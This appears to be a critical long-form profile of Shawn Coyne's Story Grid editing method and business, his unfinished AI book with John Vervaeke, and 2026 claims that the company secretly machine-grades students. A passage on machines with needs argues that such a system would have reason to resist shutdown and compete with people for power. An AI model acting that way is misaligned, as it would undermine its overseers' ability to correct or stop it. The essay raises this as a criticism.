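The best testimonials are specific. Alice Sudlow, already a professional editor, used to spend more than thirty hours on a manuscript and write dozens of pages of notes. She told Story Grid that the training immediately halved her time and let her charge more. Her account is believable evidence that the method helps editors work faster, but it doesn't show that the books got better. Randall Surles, who had never edited before he certified in 2019, went on to edit and co-ghostwrite *Operation Pineapple Express*, a New York Times bestseller, but one bestseller can't show how much the method contributed.

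Coyne's record has the same weakness on a larger scale. According to the certification page, none of his titles sold fewer than 1,000 copies and 86 percent made money, compared with about 35 percent across New York publishing. These figures may be right, but he chose many of the books himself, and some sold because of famous authors and large publicity budgets.

It's also doubtful that most of the 300-odd books he mentioned to Kleinman went through the full method. In the Story Grid interview he said that he used all of it on only one or two projects a year, each lasting two to four months. At that pace he would have finished at most forty books in twenty years. He probably used parts of the method on the rest.

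He also guaranteed Kleinman that any writer who worked through the grid diligently would succeed. Success could mean selling the book to a big publisher, deciding to self-publish it, or discovering that it needed rewriting from page one or should be abandoned. No result could count against such a guarantee, although saving someone two more years on a hopeless novel is a real benefit.

Neither Coyne nor the company appears to have run a fair test of the grid, though one wouldn't be hard to design. Some writers would revise a draft with the grid and others with an ordinary editor's notes, and readers who didn't know which was which would compare the results.

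### The company

Grahl turned the book into a business. He had run launch campaigns for authors including Daniel Pink and Hugh Howey, according to Story Grid's *3 Book Bundle*. The podcast Billion Dollar Creator credits him with having had five authors on the New York Times bestseller list at once. He is now chief executive and publisher, while Coyne has called himself founder and head of research and development. Grahl is also Coyne's editorial client.

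By 2019 Story Grid had a publishing arm, which Coyne (2019) described in *The Story Grid Universe* as a "performance space" for writers learning the craft. It publishes short guides to parts of the method as well as other books. By July 2020 the company had three podcasts, online and live courses, and a group of editors it had trained.

Certification grew into a long and expensive program. For the class that started in April 2024, Story Grid offered 30 places at $4,960 a semester. The schedule lists six semesters over three years, which would cost $29,760, but the same page also mentions nine semesters, which would cost $44,640. Students first learn to judge whether a story works, and later to guide a writer from an idea to a manuscript. They also learn how to find clients and set fees. Graduates get a listing on the company's website and free client leads. If the schedule held, the 2024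 class began its last semester in October 2026.

The main podcast stopped in May 2023 after 292 episodes. Winamp's *Story Grid Writing Podcast* lists the last one as "The Final Episode". The podcast was still in Apple's Canadian chart for book podcasts in April 2026, according to MyPodcastData's *Story Grid Writing Podcast*.

In August 2026 the company was selling the Story Grid Guild, a year-long course at $195 a month or $1,960 a year. Coyne and Grahl teach on alternate weeks, working through twenty "core scenes" that they believe every story needs. Story Grid illustrates each scene with examples from *The Matrix*, *The Hobbit*, William Goldman's *Marathon Man* and Grahl's book *The Shithead*. Members also get an AI assistant trained on more than four million words of Story Grid material.

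The company says its community has more than 40,000 writers. Most of them must be readers and listeners, since a certification class takes 30 people and a workshop still listed in the Story Grid shop in June 2025 took 45. The business looks like a small teaching company with a large audience for its free material.

### From editing to a theory of mind

Coyne's interests had meanwhile moved from how to fix stories to why people tell them. He wrote *Cognitive Dominance: A Brain Surgeon's Quest to Out-Think Fear* with the neurosurgeon Mark McLaughlin. The 2020 Story Grid primer contains some similar ideas. Coyne writes there that when something unexpected happens, a protagonist's existing knowledge fails, and she must either accept defeat or find a new way to see the problem.

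A year later he presented a much broader theory at a three-day seminar. In the slides, Story Grid's *Trinity* (2021), he calls story a "mind tool" that people use to survive, thrive and find meaning in doing both. He starts from the Toba catastrophe theory, according to which the human population fell from about a million to 10,000 some 70,000 years ago. Coyne hypothesizes that the survivors were "Story nerds", unusually good at using the past to imagine the future. In his account, guilt led them to tell stories about the people who had sacrificed themselves to save the rest, and those memorials became the pattern for every lasting story since.

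Scientists dispute whether the Toba eruption caused any such collapse. If it did, luck or living in the right place would explain equally well why some people survived. The slides quote Viktor Frankl, who credited his own return from the Nazi camps to "many lucky chances or miracles".

Coyne takes the mechanism of the theory from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication. Shannon described a sender who encodes a message and transmits it through a noisy channel to a receiver, who decodes it. In Coyne's version, the storyteller is the sender, and the code is a simulation in which characters act out choices in an invented world. The audience decodes the simulation and compares it with their own view of life. Coyne also divides story into ever smaller parts, starting with two halves, then four quadrants and eventually 324 kinds of beat. He asserts that the Story Grid can measure "objective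 quantities of Story energy".

The comparison helps show what can go wrong between a writer and a reader. But Shannon could measure information because he deliberately ignored meaning and used only the probability of each symbol. Coyne wants to measure meaning, and he gives no unit for it in his slides. He also concedes there that emotions can't be measured, which is a serious problem for a science of story.

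In January 2023 he began writing up the theory in Story Lab, a weekly newsletter. Each post was meant to stand alone and serve as a draft for part of a later book. In *STORY LAB*, Coyne explained that he would rather publish to a deadline than spend years writing in isolation. Reletter's *STORY LAB by Shawn Coyne* records 47 issues, just under a year of weekly posts.

The company called the theory Story Grid Helix Narrative Theory in its 2024 material and calls it Simulation Synthesis Theory on more recent pages. In his biography, Coyne says that the investigation behind the theory began in 1991 and that he created the Story Grid in 2015 to teach it. When the book came out, however, he described the grid as a working tool he had already been using as an editor for two decades.

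Coyne's central claim is that stories are simulations through which people learn to choose well, and that all stories share one structure because human minds evolved to need it. He combines this with ideas from Aristotle, McKee, Jung, cybernetics, quantum information theory, the theologian Paul Tillich and the fighter pilot John Boyd's model of decision-making, among other sources.

The first half of the claim is plausible, and Coyne isn't the first to make it. The second half is a large empirical claim that neither he nor anyone else appears to have tested. On his slides, he defines science as observing, measuring and repeating. A modest first test would be to have trained editors score the same novel separately and see how often they agree. Coyne did laboratory research at Harvard and would know how to set that up, but he instead took the theory into his book on AI.

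## Writing about artificial intelligence with John Vervaeke

John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist who has taught at the University of Toronto since 1994. Outside the university, he is known mostly for *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a series of YouTube lectures on why so many people feel their lives lack meaning. His curriculum vitae shows that by about 2022 he was turning the lectures into two books, and that Story Grid already had the first. Vervaeke had talked to several publishers, and he told Into the Impossible, a podcast hosted by the physicist Brian Keating, that Coyne won him over by saying he wouldn't make the book a bestseller but wanted to make it "a permanent seller".

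In October 2018, well before chatbots became popular, Vervaeke gave a talk in Toronto on why creating AI requires people to become wiser. OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that powers ChatGPT, in March 2023. Vervaeke then recorded *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take* (2023), a video essay of nearly two hours on what such machines mean for science, philosophy and spiritual life.

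Coyne got in touch almost at once. He thought the essay was important but too academic, and offered to write a version for general readers, "stepping it down without dumbing it down". Vervaeke was doubtful because he hadn't liked other people's attempts to make his work accessible, but Coyne's draft of the first part changed his mind. From then on, Coyne wrote most of the narrative, metaphors and analogies, while Vervaeke checked the argument and the science.

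Coyne came up with the title, *Mentoring the Machines*, after rejecting ideas that suggested a war with AI. He based it on Vervaeke's essay, which compared people and AI to parents and children. The cover is an odd match for the title because it imitates the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut climbs inside the ship's computer to shut it down after it has killed the rest of the crew.

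### Two parts out of four

Coyne planned a serial like those of Dickens or Stephen King's *The Green Mile*. He wanted each part to keep up with the news about AI. The four parts would follow the order of Vervaeke's essay and then be collected in a single volume.

| Installment | Planned for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Orientation* | August 1, 2023 | Published on time |
| *Origins* | September 5, 2023 | Published, exact date uncertain |
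| *Thresholds* | October 2023 | Coyne still writing in early 2024; no sign of publication |
| *Alignment* | November 2023 | No sign of publication |
| Single volume | December 2023 | No sign of publication |

Goodreads dates the e-book of *Orientation* to August 1. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln lists the 114-page paperback of Coyne and Vervaeke's *Mentoring the Machines* (2023) with a date of July 30. When he introduced Climbing Mount Sophia's *Wisdom in the Age of AI*, a recorded conversation with two other thinkers, Vervaeke said the first two parts were out. In February 2024 the writer Meghan Daum's podcast, The Unspeakeasy With Meghan Daum (2024), still described the work as "one book in four parts". Keating had read part two when he interviewed Coyne and Vervaeke around the start of 2024, and Coyne said he was writing part three.

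Open Library lists three editions under the overall title, all dated 2023. A program created Story Grid Publishing's entry on August 17 of that year, four months before the single volume was due. Publishers routinely register books in advance, so the entry shows only that Story Grid planned to publish the single volume. Early buyers were to receive all four parts as e-books and a signed hardcover when the work was complete, so if nothing more has come out, they have half of what they ordered.

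Coyne told Keating that the story was "getting ever more complex" with the third part. *Thresholds* was supposed to describe the steps by which a machine could become conscious, then rational, then wise. Coyne planned to combine Vervaeke's theory of mind, his own Simulation Synthesis Theory about what stories do for the mind, and predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict what they are about to sense and correct their mistakes. He had allowed about a month for *Thresholds*.

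The delay matters because the authors were saving their recommendations for part four. Readers have an introduction and a history instead.

The second part, *Mentoring the Machines: Origins*, covers the history of AI. The publisher's description presents AI as the last of three codes that people set out to crack, after energy, with the atomic bomb in 1945, and DNA in 1953. In the summer of 1956, it says, a small group of researchers met to crack the human mind. This account simplifies the history. Scientists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, but they couldn't cut and rejoin it for almost another twenty years. The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 proposed to make machines simulate intelligence, which engineers might manage without understanding the human mind.

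### Raising machines

When Coyne and Vervaeke announced the book in 2023, Coyne said that people already have a good model for how to treat their creations, because they have children. He described AI systems as young, vulnerable and potentially persons. He said people should help them through each stage of development instead of using them as servants, and should care for them if they want the machines to care in return. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values and flourishing, would then be largely a matter of upbringing. Coyne asked whether alignment would still be a problem once people saw the machines this way, though he admitted that children are terrifying.

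Coyne wants the commons, rather than governments or companies, to do the raising. He and Vervaeke use "the commons" to mean the shared civic life that belongs to neither the state nor the market. Coyne took the idea from a discussion of governance between Vervaeke and Jordan Hall. In his examples, neighbors keep an eye on each other's children and help each other after a snowstorm. They greet newcomers, explain how things work on the street and ask what the newcomers think. Coyne accepts that people also need a state to enforce common rules and a market to trade in, but he thinks the two have merged over roughly the past seventy years and that people have lost sight of the commons.

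Neighbors can help raise a child because the child lives among them, but a company trains a language model in its own data centers, chooses what it learns from, and can replace it at any time. The publisher's description of *Orientation* urges readers not to surrender their influence over AI "to the whims of the marketplace or the state". Most readers have very little influence, and the usual ways of gaining more are to pass laws or spend money, which depend on the state and the market. Coyne may have meant to address this problem in part four.

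Coyne also described two popular views of AI, one held by people who expect the machines to destroy everything and want the state to stop them, and the other by people who expect to get rich. He called both foolish and said that he and Vervaeke had no financial or emotional stake in AI's future. Vervaeke told Keating he found both camps' predictions "silly" because people are bad at projecting exponential growth from a graph of one variable. He prefers to talk about thresholds, points at which people will have to choose what kind of machine to build.

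But Vervaeke is closer to the pessimists than this suggests, and disagrees with them mostly about the remedy. He has compared the arrival of AI to the collapse of Bronze Age civilization, and has warned that humanity could destroy itself if it leaves AI to the forces now driving it. A list of thresholds also doesn't remove the need for predictions, since a choice two years away calls for different preparations from one fifty years away.

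### Needs of their own

Coyne's proposal depends on machines being able to care, and Vervaeke has an argument about what that would take. He starts from relevance realization, his term for how a mind picks out what matters while ignoring almost everything else. Someone crossing a road notices a truck without first considering and ruling out the color of every car, the shape of the clouds, and everything they remember about roads. Vervaeke has been publishing on this ability since at least 2009, and he thinks it is the core of intelligence. It also makes people prone to self-deception, because they sometimes ignore what they needed to see.

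The truck matters because it could kill them. Vervaeke thinks things matter to a living creature because it has to keep itself alive. He compares a fire with a paramecium, a single-celled organism. Both organize themselves, but only the paramecium moves toward food and away from poison. He calls something that maintains itself in this way "autopoietic", or self-making.

He argues that this basic caring has taken on new uses in humans, much as the tongue did when people began to speak. People now care about what is true, good and beautiful as well as about staying alive. A machine with no needs would have nothing for such care to grow from. Programmers could still give it rules, but Vervaeke doubts they would hold, since the system might reorganize itself in ways nobody foresaw. The blog post *an interesting video about implications* (2023) records his advice in the video essay not to code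 rules and values into the machines. He wanted people to ask, "What would it be for these machines to flourish for themselves?"

This is a serious argument, but it doesn't establish as much as Coyne needs it to. Even if Vervaeke is right that caring about truth requires having needs, having needs isn't enough to make something care about truth. The paramecium and many people all have needs, but the paramecium has no interest in truth and those people have little.

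Needs could also make a machine more dangerous. A system that has to maintain itself has a reason to resist being switched off and to compete with people for electricity. Vervaeke grants that parents have no guarantee of how their children will turn out. But children start out weak and grow slowly, and they inherit a capacity for attachment that took millions of years to evolve. A machine built to maintain itself would have none of these traits unless someone worked out how to build them in.

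Vervaeke's choice between programming rules and raising something that cares also leaves out what AI companies mostly do. They train a model on huge amounts of human writing. Then people or other models grade its answers, and the company adjusts the model to make well-graded answers more likely. This is neither programming rules nor much like raising a child. A book on alignment for general readers ought to cover the open question of whether such training can produce reliably good behavior.

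Vervaeke is more careful than Coyne, who talks as if a new form of life were already emerging. Vervaeke told Keating that giving machines bodies and needs is a choice, that it would take an enormous industrial effort, and that people might decide against it. In his May 2025 lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, he credited language models with forms of general intelligence but said that they lack embodiment and caring, which by his own argument means there is not yet a machine to mentor.

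If machines never meet his condition, most of the comparison with children fails. Nobody can neglect a machine that needs nothing, and it would not be grateful for care. "Mentoring" it would mean only training it. Part of Coyne's point would still hold, because human conduct would shape the machines, as a parent's example shapes a child, through what people write and how the machines' makers grade them. But the machines would not care about people in return.

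It would also be hard to tell when a machine had crossed the line. Vervaeke thinks the job of consciousness is to pick out what is relevant in situations that are new, complicated and poorly defined, and he suggests checking whether a machine does this "for itself". This is difficult to check because a machine could handle an unfamiliar problem very well without the outcome mattering to it, and its answers alone might not show whether it mattered.

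### What readers made of it

*Mentoring the Machines* seems to have had no reviews in newspapers or academic journals. On Goodreads, *Orientation* has four written reviews and nineteen ratings, fifteen of them four or five stars. One reader called it a "decent read for a layperson", which is some evidence that Coyne kept his promise to Vervaeke.

The only substantial review is by a reader named Elena, from December 2023. She liked the book's questions and agreed that companies chasing short-term profit were the wrong ones to train AI. She had reservations about the comparison with children, writing that human compassion is limited and people may not be able to extend it to machines. She also wasn't sure that society could spare the resources to mentor machines while so many children lack a basic education.

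Coyne could reply that caring isn't a fixed quantity, as parents find out when they have a second child. But time and money are more or less fixed, and her objection gets stronger if the machines turn out to need nothing, because then the care would be wasted. Neither author appears to have answered her.

### Can a chatbot tell a good story?

Coyne applied the same idea about caring to his own trade. He told Keating that he used to tell his son stories about a character called Concrete Boy. As a joke, he asked his son to write one, and his son had ChatGPT do it. Coyne found the result "very pedestrian" because the changes were all on the surface, with none in the character's mind or spirit. He expected chatbots to stay superficial until they could care and had intentions of their own, and he thought people who relied on them for stories would soon lose readers' interest.

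The claim that the stories are shallow is separate from the claim that they are shallow because the machine doesn't care. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon report an experiment relevant to both in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They had AI models and graduates of creative writing programs imitate award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Readers then compared the passages without knowing which were written by AI. When the researchers only gave the models instructions, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while ordinary readers were divided. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages for both quality and style.

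The first result fits Coyne's low opinion of the chatbots he was using, but the second counts against his explanation. The extra training gave the model better examples to learn from. It didn't provide a body, needs or anything to care about, and the writing still improved enough to beat trained humans. So "it doesn't care" now looks like a poor explanation for bad prose, at least. Coyne could fairly object that 450 words is only about a page and a half, and that he had found the chatbots unable to change a character over a whole story. A passage that short can't show whether a model could write *Pride and Prejudice*.

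Coyne told Keating that another reason machines need bodies is that they must have their own experience of the world before they can create anything truly new. He gave his own speech as an example of novelty, since nobody had ever said what he was saying in quite that way. Chatbots constantly produce sentences that nobody has written before, so he must have meant a deeper kind of originality, but he didn't say how to recognize it.

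Coyne still checked many of his propositions with ChatGPT while writing *Thresholds*, and found it "a wonderful resource" for ideas already in circulation. He was less impressed by its ability to find the metaphors that hold a story together. He hoped that AI helpers would push writers past clichés, so that a new *Hobbit* might come out every week, or even every day. He thought chatbots themselves wrote in clichés, but a tool that can recognize clichés could be good at warning a writer who is about to use one.

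### AI at Story Grid

Coyne's most practical idea for AI was to use it in teaching. He told Keating that Story Grid had moved away from lectures toward short exercises with quick feedback, and that AI could give students some of that feedback before they spoke to a teacher. The company now sells something similar. Its year-long course includes an AI assistant, which it values at $997, that analyzes scenes and answers questions at any hour. The product is modest, but Coyne can no longer say, as he did in 2023, that he has no financial interest in AI.

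In 2026 two editors accused the company of going much further. One had paid to train as a mentor in Story Grid's writing program, which charges students $1,200 a month. In *Editor vs. Predator*, posted around May on the Substack newsletter Plot & Pen, she writes that in April Coyne required all the mentors to analyze a scene on a 34-page form, unpaid, and that one of them spent eighteen hours on it. She concluded that a program had marked the forms, because answers were marked wrong for a misspelling or a single missing word. After many mentors quit, she doubted that Coyne and his chief executive, Tim Grahl, could handle every student's weekly work without AI.

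In June 2026, Dave Reed, who had mentored for the company for more than two years, made a stronger charge in *Ethical Disclosure Is Required*. He wrote that the program would be "entirely machine-graded" from then on and that the company wasn't telling prospective students. He joked that Coyne had drunk his own *Mentoring the Machines* Kool-Aid. But Reed called his expected dismissal a rumor and said he could only speculate about how Coyne would give feedback to more than a hundred students.

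The evidence that AI graded students is weak. Marking an answer wrong over one misspelled word is typical of a simple answer-checking program, and a language model would probably have accepted the answer. The forms were also tests for mentors, not students' stories. A hundred assignments a week, at half an hour each, would take fifty hours. That would be a very heavy load for Coyne alone. Two people could share it, though they would have little time left to run a company. Both critics also sell editing services, and Reed used his post to announce a rival course.

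In July 2026, Story Grid was still advertising expert feedback that would bring visible improvement every week. Neither Coyne nor Grahl appears to have responded publicly to the accusations. They could settle the matter by telling students whether a person or an AI reads their work.

If the accusations are true, Coyne has gone beyond what he suggested to Keating, which was that students get feedback from AI before talking to a teacher. He would also be at odds with Vervaeke, who doesn't believe that today's language models can do a teacher's job of showing students how to think and how to care. In the same interview, Vervaeke said that former students who write to him ten or fifteen years later have forgotten most of the facts he taught them, but remember that he showed them how to do both.
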